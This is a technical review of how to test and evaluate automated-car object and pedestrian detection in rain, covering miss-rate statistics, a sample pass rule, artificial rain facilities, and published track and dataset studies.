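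The guarantee is also an average over images and kinds of object. In an image with nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector that misses only the pedestrian has missed just 10% of the objects. It could do this in every such image and still meet a 20% limit on missed objects. A pedestrian test would need a separate limit for pedestrians, probably much lower than 20%.

Taylor and colleagues tested the baseline on DAWN, a small collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow. They set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. On images not used to set the thresholds, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4%. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. Keeping misses within the 20% limit produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, depending on the weather. The paper gives no separate figures for rain, which accounts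 for 187 of the 889 images.

Darkness had a much larger effect. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 30 images a second, the higher figure comes to more than 3,500 false boxes a second. No tracker could be expected to sort these out reliably, so the car would be useless even with misses kept within the guaranteed 20%.

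Lowering the threshold also can't recover a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no usable box. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept almost every box, including those with scores as low as 0.001, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

They therefore propose making the trade-off explicit. The developer chooses λ, the number of false alarms that are acceptable to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p expected false alarms, while dropping it costs λp. The best rule is to keep the box if:

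p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the car keeps every box that has at least a 10% chance of containing a real object. A second model estimates that chance from the detector's outputs, such as the box's score, its size and how it overlaps with other boxes.

The formula also shows how much weight more familiar scores give to missed objects relative to false alarms. Researchers often choose a threshold by maximising F1, which combines precision and recall. Taylor and colleagues calculate that, with their method, this amounts to treating one missed object as only about 1.8 times as bad as one false alarm, a ratio few people would accept for pedestrians.

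Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather hardly changed the total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold chosen for the same λ. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based methods that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog. The estimated probabilities are also less reliable in unfamiliar weather. Of the boxes in fog that the model rated about 9% likely to be real, 17% were. Much of the evaluation of the new method is still only planned, including tests of a version that would add a guarantee on misses. For now, the study is better evidence of the trade-offs of a low miss rate than of a way to achieve one in rain.

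### How many encounters are enough

If a car detects the pedestrian in time in all 20 wet runs, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. With a failure probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately:

p = 3/n

| Encounters without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
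|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty perfect runs cannot rule out that the car misses one pedestrian in eight. If the tester sees one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters. It would then take around 475 encounters to support a claim that the car misses no more than 1% of pedestrians.

Successive video frames are not independent, so counting each one as a separate encounter overstates the evidence. A tester who counted the 300 images in a ten-second video as 300 encounters would claim a miss rate below 1% based on a single pedestrian. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same encounter. With m = 300 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 images provide about as much evidence as two independent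 images.

Even a large set of images can include few at the distances that matter. The Virginia Tech set has 279 images of the pedestrian dummy in clear daylight, spread fairly evenly from 4 to 214 metres. Only about 30 of them fall within 26 metres, the distance a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a wet road, and they all show the same dummy.

Track runs are not always independent of each other. Three hundred runs with one dummy under one set of sprinklers show only how the car handles that dummy under those sprinklers. To draw conclusions about pedestrians in general, the tester has to vary the people, clothing, light and rain.

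Showing that rain makes detection worse takes far fewer runs than showing that a car is safe in rain. Suppose a tester runs 60 cases both wet and dry. The car detects the pedestrian in time only in the dry run in eight cases and only in the wet run in one, and the result is the same in the other 51. If rain made no difference, the chance that at least eight of the nine differing cases would be wet-run failures is about 2%. A tester can therefore detect a serious loss with 60 pairs of runs, although 60 wet runs without a failure would still be weak evidence of safety.

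### A sample pass rule

The rule below is for an automated car with a rainfall limit of 40 mm/h, on town roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h. It covers one band of rain, and the developer would need separate rules for lighter rain and for rain close to 40 mm/h.

| Item | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 25–35 mm/h over each minute, measured at several points along the car's path; drop sizes recorded | A band that testers can hold, below the car's limit |
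| Car and road | Approach at 50 km/h; wet road that allows braking at 5 m/s² | Speed limit and measured grip |
| Detection | Confirmed track while the pedestrian is at least 30 m away, at the confidence threshold used on the road | 26 m to stop, plus a margin of 4 m |
| Late detections | None in 300 approaches, spread over 30 combinations of dummy, clothing, position and light | At most 1% late, with 95% confidence |
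| Collisions | None in the same 300 approaches | No contact is acceptable if the car has room to stop |
| False braking | No hard braking without cause in 10 hours of recorded driving in this band | At most about one in three hours, with 95% confidence |
| Dry comparison | Each combination repeated once without water; both detection distances reported | No pass mark |

The tester measures rain along the car's path because, as Xia and colleagues argue, the car drives through changing local conditions that one fixed gauge can't measure. The time and area over which rainfall is averaged also matter. Jones and colleagues warn that a sensor that works at 50 mm/h in a test chamber may fail outdoors when weather radar gives the same figure, because the radar averages over about a square kilometre and parts of that area get much heavier rain.

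The pedestrian has to be visible from well beyond 30 metres in these runs. When a pedestrian steps out at a shorter distance, the tester should score that run separately, by impact speed. If the car slows down before it detects anyone, the tester can recalculate the required distance for the lower speed.

Some of the numbers are calculated from others. The formula gives 26 metres from the speed, the grip and a half-second delay between the confirmed track and braking. A 1% limit and 95% confidence require a sample of 300 runs, assuming that all the runs are independent. If misses within each group of ten similar runs had a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1.9%.

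Several parts of the rule are value judgements: the 1% limit, the 95% confidence, the 4-metre margin, the ban on any contact and the choice of people to include. A rule that left out children or wheelchair users would be easier to pass, and the statistics would look just as good. The false-braking limit is partly a practical compromise, because rain this heavy rarely lasts long and ten hours of it may take a long time to collect. One needless emergency stop every three hours would be far too many in normal service, so the developer would also need much longer recordings in lighter rain.

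A written pass rule lets other people see and challenge an assessor's decision about how many late detections to accept. The assessor must make that decision even when combining evidence from several kinds of test, the approach Jones and colleagues prefer. They prefer it partly because manufacturers may design a car to pass a fixed test rather than to drive safely, which is a good reason to vary the cases and keep some of them secret.

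A large fleet that meets the 1% limit would still regularly detect pedestrians late. If 1,000 of these cars drove through an hour of such rain, each passing 50 pedestrians, they would pass 50,000 in total. If one in 1,000 of those pedestrians stepped into a car's path with enough room for it to stop, that would be 50 people in the hour, and detecting 1% of them late would mean one late detection every two hours. The 4-metre margin would prevent only some of the resulting collisions. Testing against a 0.1% limit would take 3,000 approaches, or 500 hours on the track at ten minutes each.

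## Track tests under artificial rain

A rule that calls for 25 to 35 mm/h of rain along the car's path is useful only if test sites can produce it. Most sites spray water from nozzles above the road. The rain plant at DigiTrans, a proving ground in Austria, covers a lane 100 metres long and 6 metres wide, and at 100 mm/h it needs about 1,000 litres of water a minute. On the Smart Roads in Virginia, towers every 10 metres spray a stretch of about 200 metres. PAVIN, a platform run by the French institute Cerema, makes rain and fog in a controlled space. Xia and colleagues describe a smaller rig that changes the rainfall by switching layers of rain on and off.

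The length of the wet stretch limits what a site can test. A car crosses 100 metres in about seven seconds at 50 km/h and in less than four at 100 km/h. A car that waits outside the rain enters with a dry windscreen, so the tester has to wet the glass first or accept that the image will get worse during the run. Outdoors, wind blows the spray sideways, and a kinked hose can weaken the flow to part of the track.

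### Whether the drops resemble rain

Rain from a nozzle can match the intensity of natural rain but fall too slowly. Natural raindrops fall far enough to reach their final speed, about 6.5 metres a second for a drop 2 mm across. If the same drop starts from rest 3 metres above the road, it is falling at only about 4.8 metres a second when it passes a camera 1.3 metres up. Rainfall intensity measures how much water reaches the ground in a given time, so at the same intensity, slower drops mean more water in the air at any moment, in this case about a third more. A drop that starts 10 metres up has almost reached its final speed when it passes the camera.

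Drop size matters more. Xia and colleagues compared nozzle rain with natural rain by counting drops of each size and speed. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster, and heavier rain has more of them. The nozzle rain had many small, slow drops at every setting. Its drops followed the natural relation between size and speed in some places but hardly did in others. Xia and colleagues suggest that the nozzles break the water up too finely or cover parts of the area poorly.

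In an extreme case, artificial rain of 20 mm/h would consist entirely of drops 0.5 mm across, which fall at about 2 metres a second. By the formulas used earlier for natural rain and for spray, an object 50 metres away would keep only 43% of its contrast in a camera image, compared with 89% in natural rain of the same intensity. The drops on the glass would also be smaller and would probably blur the image less. Increasing the water flow does not correct either difference.

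In a lidar experiment at Cerema's platform, cited by Xia and colleagues, the number of laser points returned from a target fell as the rainfall rose from 20 mm/h, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Heavier rain is unlikely to have improved the lidar's view. The recovery may instead reflect a change in the size and spread of the drops, because the experimenters switched nozzles between settings. They also estimated the rainfall from the water flow and the area instead of measuring it.

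### Set and measured rainfall

The European project ROADVIEW checked two sites by comparing the rainfall they had set with the rainfall that instruments measured. One was PAVIN, and the other was the outdoor rain field at CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. Xia and colleagues report these averages:

| Site | Set (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
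| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A car tested at a setting of 50 mm/h would have been exposed to 31 mm/h of rain at one site and 39 mm/h at the other. If its developer then made 50 mm/h the rain limit in the operational design domain, that limit would be well above any rain the car had been tested in. No single correction works for CARISSMA, because the shortfall grows with the setting. If the trend between the last two settings continued, a tester there would need a setting of about 84 mm/h to get 50 mm/h of rain.

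The error has a modest effect on contrast if only falling drops are considered. With natural drop sizes, an object 50 metres away keeps 85% of its contrast at 31 mm/h and 81% at 50 mm/h. But the amount of water reaching the windscreen is proportional to the rainfall, so at CARISSMA's highest setting in the table, the glass would receive 38% less water than the tester intended. These figures are also averages, and ROADVIEW found that the rain could be uneven within a site.

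### Rating the rain along a path

Xia and colleagues, most of whom work at Tongji University in Shanghai, developed a way to rate the rain a car meets as it drives through such an uneven field. They describe each possible path by the natural rainfall it best represents, the uncertainty of that figure, and how closely the drops resemble natural ones. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the rainfall at points along the path, and count the drops in a grid of 32 sizes by 32 speeds.
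2. For each point, pick natural rain of nearly the same intensity and average its drop counts.
3. Compare the two grids with a measure of similarity normally used for images, and deduct for drops whose size and speed do not occur in the natural samples or whose numbers are far off. The result is a realism score, where 1 is a perfect match.
4. Average the rainfall along the path, giving more weight to points with realistic drops.
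5. Calculate the uncertainty from how much the rainfall varies along the path. Widen it if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a sensor responds differently than it does in natural rain.
6. Compare the drops along the whole path with natural rain of the intensity found in step 4, which gives the path's final realism score.

The weighted average in step 4 is:

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its realism score. Suppose a path has two points, one with 10 mm/h and a score of 0.6, and one with 20 mm/h and a score of 0.2. The plain average is 15 mm/h, but the equivalent intensity is 12.5 mm/h because the drops at the first point are more like real rain, so that point gets more weight.

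As a reference for natural rain, Xia and colleagues used more than 10,000 one-minute samples that a disdrometer had recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. They then measured the artificial rain at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They also aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and strength of the returned points with those in RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made in natural rain.

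| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

All six paths come from the site's "drizzle" setting, but their averages range from 6 to 16 mm/h, which is moderate to heavy rain on the American Meteorological Society's scale. The wettest path gets two and a half times as much water as the driest, although both fit within the width of one lane. A car driven slightly further to the left on a second run therefore gets a different amount of rain.

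Xia and colleagues prefer Paths IV and VI, which have the smallest uncertainties and lidar results close to those in natural rain. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar received far more points from the dummy there than in natural rain, which raised the path's uncertainty from 0.38 to 0.87. The drops were least like rain on Paths II and III, the wettest part of the track, so wetness alone is a poor basis for choosing a test path.

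The small uncertainties call for some caution. The ±0.31 for Path IV applies to the average along the path, while rainfall at single points varies by about 17% around that average. How much poor realism widens the uncertainty depends on factors the researchers chose. They also interpolated the rain on Path VI from Paths IV and V instead of measuring it directly, and averaging two uneven paths tends to produce a smoother one. Even the preferred paths score less than half the maximum for realism.

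Ordinary measures of evenness, which use only the rainfall at each point, gave the same two paths. The extra work did not change the choice in this test, but it revealed the unnatural drops in Paths II and III. A site with little equipment could start by mapping its rainfall and keeping cars on the path where it is most even.

The method still needs more data for storms and cameras. Its samples of natural rain stop at 20 mm/h, so it cannot yet rate rain of 50 mm/h, and the sensor check used a lidar. Xia and colleagues suggest that contrast, sharpness or detection confidence could replace the lidar measurements in camera tests, but they warn that exposure, lighting and background also affect these measures.

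### Water on the windscreen alone

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) avoided the problem of uneven rain by carrying the water on the car. A pump sprayed one litre a minute over the whole windscreen while the wipers ran at a medium continuous speed. One litre a minute is roughly what a windscreen of 1.2 square metres, with the slope assumed earlier, would collect at 40 km/h in natural rain of 29 mm/h. The road was dry, the air ahead was clear, and no water was aimed at the radar.

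AAA tested four 2020 models: the Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Tiguan. It left the Tiguan out of the braking results after finding that its AEB relied on radar alone. AAA drove the other three at 25 and 35 mph (40 and 56 km/h) toward a soft dummy car standing in the lane. It planned four dry runs and four wet runs for each car at each speed.

AAA reports collisions in 17% of the wet runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. In the dry, there were none at the lower speed and 17% at the higher. The results for each car look quite different from these totals:

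| Car and speed | Collisions, dry | Collisions, wet | Fastest wet impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | none |
| Buick, 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 km/h |
| Hyundai, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | none |
| Hyundai, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | none |
| Toyota, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 19 km/h |
| Toyota, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 36 km/h |

AAA stopped the Toyota's 25 mph wet runs after two collisions, to avoid damaging the car. The published collision rate of 17% fits two collisions in the 12 planned runs, but only ten runs took place, which makes the rate 20%.

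The whole increase came from the Toyota, which stopped in all eight dry runs and hit the target in five of six wet ones. If the water had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the wet runs would be about 0.3%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The Hyundai stopped every time, and the Buick did slightly better in the wet runs than in the dry ones. Water on the glass badly affected only one of the three systems, so the totals don't show that it makes a typical car crash in a third of its encounters at 35 mph. Nobody could have predicted from the dry runs at 25 mph which system would be affected.

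The Toyota's runs also show why testers have to record more than the detection distance. At 25 mph, it warned the driver about 23 metres from the target in the dry and 24 metres in artificial rain. In one rain run, it then began braking only 7 metres away, instead of the usual 18. In the other, it began braking at the usual distance but still hit the target at 19 km/h. Its average deceleration in that run was about 2.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3.7 in the dry runs, even though the road was equally dry. The system may have lost the target while braking, or its confidence in the detection may have dropped, making it brake more gently. AAA's measurements can't show which.

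AAA also tested lane keeping, which depends on the camera. With water on the windscreen, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs, and the Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs. These results suggest that the water impaired the cameras, even in cars whose emergency braking hardly changed.

None of the targets was a pedestrian. The dummy car was 1.7 metres wide and stood still in the middle of the lane, where the dry radar could help find it. A child is much narrower, returns a weaker radar echo and may be moving. The Hyundai's perfect record is therefore weak evidence that it would stop for a child in the same conditions.

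### Detection range at 21 and 40 mm/h

In *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), Cowan and Stowe of Virginia Tech drove towards a vehicle and a dummy person on the Smart Roads, with rain in the air as well as on the sensors. They used a scenario for collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), with rain averaging 21 mm/h at one setting and 40 mm/h at the other. They examined how far away each sensor could still detect the target.

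| Sensor | Loss of detection range at 40 mm/h |
|---|---|
| Long-range and short-range cameras | at least 60% |
| Object camera, with detection software made for driver assistance | 20%, vehicle only |
| Lidar | about 40%, depending partly on the target |
| Radar | about 20% for the vehicle, more for the dummy |

The lidar lost about 1% of its range for each 1 mm/h of rain. All the sensors lost the most performance at long range, where the signal from the target was already weak.

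A 60% loss of detection distance would matter in town. A camera that detects a pedestrian from 60 metres in the dry would detect her from only 24 metres in this rain, about two metres less than a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a wet road. With a 20% loss, the camera would detect her from 48 metres, and the car would have plenty of room to stop.

Falling drops alone can't easily account for the larger loss, because with natural drop sizes an object 50 metres away keeps about 83% of its contrast at 40 mm/h. Water on the glass, unnaturally fine drops or a detector that performs poorly in rain could each have contributed. Cowan and Stowe suggest that the object camera did better because of its specialised software. That seems plausible, but other differences between the cameras may also have helped.

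The object camera, which is the closest of the cameras in this study to what a manufacturer would install, detected only the vehicle, so the most relevant result does not cover pedestrians. Testers cannot apply the 20% figure to pedestrians, particularly because the radar lost more range for the dummy than for the vehicle. They also cannot safely assume that a production system would lose 60%.

### How five detectors saw the same pedestrian

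*Perception Characteristics Distance* tested five general-purpose object detectors, without retraining them, on SensorRainFall, a set of images from the same track. The results below are for the pedestrian dummy. They are given in metres as aPCD, the average distance of reliable detection over a range of strict and lenient settings.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
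|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

By day, rain shortened the detection distance of four of the five detectors by between 7% and 44%, while GLIP's increased by a quarter. On the rainy night, GLIP did almost as well as it had on the clear day. Deformable DETR lost more than four fifths of its range, although it had nearly matched GLIP in clear weather.

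Street lamps made all five worse at finding the pedestrian but four of the five better at finding the vehicle. Perhaps the lamps lit the rain and the wet road behind the dummy, so it stood out less than it did under headlamps alone. The study didn't test this, and one dummy under one set of lamps isn't enough to show that street lighting worsens pedestrian detection in rain.

The results for the daytime rain are different when measured by average precision. Four of the five detectors had a higher AP50:95, which rewards accurate boxes, in the rain than in clear weather, although the dummy was on average 45 metres farther away. DyHead, for example, rose from 0.093 to 0.147, and only Deformable DETR fell. One possible reason is that the detectors placed their boxes more accurately in the rain but gave them lower confidence scores, since the level of the scores affects aPCD but not AP. A developer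 could therefore use the same photographs to claim that rain helps or harms detection, depending on the measure.

The dummy's clothing may have contributed. It wore a plastic poncho in both wet and dry runs, and in pilot tests the poncho produced a "halo" that made the dummy easier to see. The halo may have differed between wet and dry runs, because wet plastic under a grey sky may shine differently from dry plastic in clear daylight. People in dark, soaked coats have no such outline, so the distances for them could be shorter.

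The uneven distances are a smaller problem for aPCD than for an average over all images, because aPCD fits a curve to the scores at each distance. But if the rainy images leave gaps at some distances, the curve there is partly a guess. The lack of clear-night images is more serious, because Deformable DETR might have managed only 5 metres even on a dry night. The two rainy columns without street lamps are better evidence about darkness, because both include rain, and four of the five detectors did worse at night.

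The rainfall rate is also unclear. The main text of *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 64 mm/h, while its supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h. Cowan and Stowe's report, to which the main text refers, gives averages of 21 and 40 mm/h. With natural drops, an object 100 metres away would keep 79% of its contrast at 20 mm/h and 61% at 64 mm/h. Until the discrepancy is resolved, nobody can use these results to set a rainfall limit, but the ranking of detectors within each condition remains valid.

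The researchers also tested five models that outline an object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. For the pedestrian, their aPCD ranged from 6 to 24 metres on the clear day and was zero for all five on the rainy night. They failed even when the dummy was large in the image, where most of the box detectors still did well. This could be a real weakness of these models, but since all five failed, it is also worth checking for errors in the hand-drawn outlines or the scoring.

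### Position errors at DigiTrans

A pedestrian's position matters as well as whether the car has found her. At DigiTrans, Li and colleagues, from Graz University of Technology, measured how rain affected the sideways position that a Mobileye camera reported for other cars. They drove seven manoeuvres, such as following, overtaking and cutting in, at two speeds each and repeated every one three times. They ran the wipers in the rain. The camera results were:

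| Condition | Average error (cm) | Spread of the middle half of errors (cm) | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry road | 2 | 15 | 140 |
| Day, wet road, no rain | 11 | 15 | 187 |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 1 | 20 | 173 |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 3 | 24 | 162 |
| Night, dry road | 6 | 14 | 217 |
| Night, 25 mm/h | 9 | 17 | 265 |

Errors to the left and right can cancel out in an average, so the spread of the errors better shows the effect of falling rain. By day, the camera's spread grew by more than half between the dry road and rain of 100 mm/h, but only to 24 cm. The lidar's spread grew from 22 to 38 cm. When the camera had already detected a car at close range, even a cloudburst caused fairly small errors in the car's measured position.

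The differences between average errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm have no practical meaning, because Li and colleagues took the true positions from a lidar-based reference system on the roof that had a sideways error of about 3 cm when they checked it against satellite positioning. The outlier counts are also hard to interpret. A standard box plot counts an error as an outlier only if it lies far outside the middle half of the errors, so fewer errors qualify when that middle half is more spread out. This could explain why there were fewer outliers at 100 mm/h than at 25 mm/h.

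A larger gap is that these errors cover only the cars that the camera reported. If rain had made the camera lose a car for two seconds, those seconds would not count toward the average error, so the results can't show how often the camera missed something. The results also include no pedestrians. The night runs had good artificial lighting and no rain above 25 mm/h, so the study did not test a dark road in a storm.

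Tests at the plant could fill these gaps. *The Rain Test Domain*, which describes the facility, lists response time and false positive and false negative rates among the things testers can measure there. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the driving tests also checked how well the sensors found lane markings in better and worse condition at different rainfall intensities. A similar series with pedestrian dummies would be more useful here than further measurements of cars a few metres ahead.

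### Rain in a wind tunnel

In a wind tunnel, the car or sensor stays still while a fan drives air and water at it. This reproduces the flow of rain over the glass at motorway speed, which a short track can't sustain for long. A tester can keep a sensor at the equivalent of 100 km/h for ten minutes, watch drops gather and run, and then change one variable, such as the drop size or the angle of the glass.

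In the wind-tunnel work at Ontario Tech University in Canada, Pao and colleagues found that large drops blurred the image most, so the size of the drops the nozzles produce matters. A tunnel that sprays a fine mist could make a camera's image look pale without producing the large blurred patches that hide a pedestrian.

The tester also has to decide how much water represents a given storm. Under the ratios Pao and colleagues used, imitating a drive at 100 km/h through natural rain of 10 mm/h would take 100 mm/h at the sensor. By simple geometry, an upright surface would need only 43 mm/h, and 100 mm/h would represent natural rain of 23 mm/h. If testers published both the amount of water measured at the sensor and the storm it is meant to represent, others could apply their own conversion.

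A tunnel is too short for a car to approach a pedestrian from 100 metres and brake, or for much haze to build up between them. But testers could photograph the drops that form on the glass in the tunnel at each speed, then adjust a sprayer like AAA's until it produces a similar pattern on a moving car. Driving that car towards a pedestrian dummy on a dry track would show how much of the loss in detection distance comes from drops on the glass alone.

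## Tests on images recorded in natural rain

Images from ordinary streets contain things that sprinkler and wind tunnel tests leave out, such as storm light, spray from lorries and real people under umbrellas. The tester cannot control any of these, and wet images usually differ from dry ones in more than the rain.

### From a wet street to a score

A research team drives with a camera for months, or collects other people's dashboard camera recordings, and picks out still images. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian, vehicle and other object on their list, and someone tags each image with the weather. The tester then scores the detector separately on images taken in rain and in dry weather, and reports the difference in recall or average precision (AP).

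Small decisions about how a test is set up affect its result. Brophy and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs in which rain is rare, and tested them on street images from BDD100K. The two collections label different classes, so the researchers kept only the shared ones and counted riders as pedestrians. They also left out night images, because a camera can keep image brightness roughly steady by day but not after dark. Including those images would have mixed the effect of darkness with that of rain.

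### The public image sets

The table compares five image sets. The rain counts for BDD100K come from Brophy and colleagues, for DAWN from Taylor and colleagues, and for ACDC from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026). The table leaves out SensorRainFall, the image set used in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, because its rain came from sprinklers.

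| Set | Images in rain | Labelled objects | Record of the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 2,903 by day | ten classes, including pedestrians, riders and cars | tag only |
| ACDC | 1,661 | people, cars, buses and trucks, among others | tag only |
| DAWN | 187 | vehicles and people | tag only |
| SMART-Rain | about 5,000, some in mixed weather | objects in boxes | rain sensor on the car |
| RainSense | 728 recordings, including 145 in clear weather and 214 in light rain | one dummy | disdrometer, in mm/h |

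The datasets with the most varied streets have the least detailed records of the rain. A tester who has only a "rain" tag can't plot detection against rainfall intensity, and will underestimate the effect of falling rain if the tag also covers images of wet streets. Suppose falling rain lowers a detector's recall by 15% and a wet street alone doesn't lower it. If a third of the images tagged "rain" show only a wet street, the measured loss is 10%.

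*SMART-Rain* (2023) used a sensor to log the rain at the car while several forward-facing cameras recorded. *RainSense* instead set up a laser disdrometer to measure the rain and placed a dummy at various distances at nine intersections on a campus. Researchers can use the *RainSense* images to study how detection changes between 5 and 15 mm/h, but the images all show the same dummy.

nuScenes, another large and widely used driving set, is harder to use for this purpose. According to Brophy and colleagues, the records that come with it, and with the Waymo and ApolloScape sets, often contain no information on the weather. A tester would first have to sort the images by eye. *Rainy WCity* does consist of real rain, but its annotators labelled regions of the image by type instead of drawing boxes. Two people standing together can form a single region, so the labels don't directly give a count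 of missed pedestrians.

The smaller sets also have problems. DAWN has 1,027 released images but no official division into training and test images, so two teams reporting a score on DAWN may have tested on different images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes ACDC as evenly divided among its weather categories. However, Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 images in rain and about 490 each in fog, snow and darkness, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

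### Two studies from Galway and Limerick

Early tests showed small losses in detection accuracy. Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote that researchers had largely neglected the effect of rain on detection. Brophy and colleagues report that average precision (AP) in that study fell in rain by 2% for the YOLOv3 detector and by 5% for Faster R-CNN.

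Brophy and colleagues then tested seven detectors on BDD100K. The team came from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the car-camera maker Valeo, which part-funded the work. They found no systematic loss in rain. Scores fell most for large objects, for which the AP50:95 of a detector called RTMDet dropped by an eighth, from 0.512 to 0.448. Scores for medium-sized objects generally rose a little, for example from 0.264 to 0.272 for the largest YOLOv8 model.

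A "medium" object here covers between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. For the example camera from earlier sections, an adult falls in that range from roughly 14 to 43 metres away, which includes the 26 metres a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a wet road. The scores for medium objects are not enough to conclude that rain does no harm to pedestrian detection at that distance, because the group also contains cars that are much farther away and the study has no separate scores for pedestrians. The dashboard cameras also differed from the example camera, so the distances would differ too.

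The researchers also sorted the errors by type. In rain, all seven detectors confused one class with another less often and missed a smaller share of objects, but six of them placed their boxes less accurately. Average recall still fell by 1%, probably because it also depends on how closely the boxes fit the objects.

To find out why rain might help, Brophy and colleagues examined the pixels of 210 rainy and 1,905 dry images in which annotators had outlined the objects. In the rainy images, colours were 20% less saturated on the objects and 26% less saturated in the background. The background was also less detailed, but the objects were not. A plainer background could make a car or a person easier to pick out, though the researchers call this speculative. The rainy images might also just have been recorded in plainer places, such as motorways.

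The group's other 2025 study, *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection*, tried to vary only the rain between the camera and its target. The rain was probably artificial. In the doctoral thesis *On the impact of rain on computer vision in automotive applications*, Brophy (2025) says that controlled data for this research came from the engineering company AVL's test centre in Roding, Germany. The centre has a 1,700-square-metre hall that generates rain and fog, according to the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo.

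The researchers ran four object detectors, a model that outlines objects and a program that reads text. The harm from rain grew with distance and varied between models. Rain affected the text reader more at certain distances.

The two studies are compatible, because the BDD100K result averages over near and far objects and over drizzle and downpours, and a loss confined to distant objects in heavy rain would hardly change that average. The controlled study is better evidence of the effect of falling drops, while the BDD100K study shows how well detectors perform on wet streets in ordinary dashboard camera footage. Neither study gives a miss rate for pedestrians at a known rainfall.

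### Detectors trained only on clear days

To test how detectors perform in bad weather when trained only on clear images, Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and measured a baseline on 3,563 more. They then ran the detectors, without further training, on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table lists the detectors from least to most affected, with the loss in AP50 compared with the clear images.

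| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |

Recall, which matters more for safety, also fell. The detectors found 45% to 59% of the people in the clear images, 34% to 48% in rain and 25% to 39% at night. Street images can include many people who are far away or partly hidden, so the low recall in clear weather doesn't mean that a car would miss half the pedestrians in front of it.

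Darkness reduced every detector's performance more than rain did, for every class of object. For people, the loss at night was roughly one and a half to two times the loss in rain. Taylor and colleagues also found that darkness had the larger effect when they set a separate confidence threshold for each condition. Neither result covers rain at night.

Mahin and colleagues found far larger losses in rain than Brophy and colleagues did. Faster R-CNN lost about 3% of its AP50 in Brophy and colleagues' study and 19% in Mahin and colleagues'. The choice of dry images probably matters more here than Mahin and colleagues' decision to train only on clear images, since the COCO photographs used in the other study also contain little rain. Brophy and colleagues took wet and dry images from the same collection, and their detectors had trained on neither. Mahin and colleagues tested dry performance on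 the collection their detectors had trained on, and wet performance on another collection with different streets, cameras and annotators. Detectors usually do worse on an unfamiliar collection, even in dry weather.

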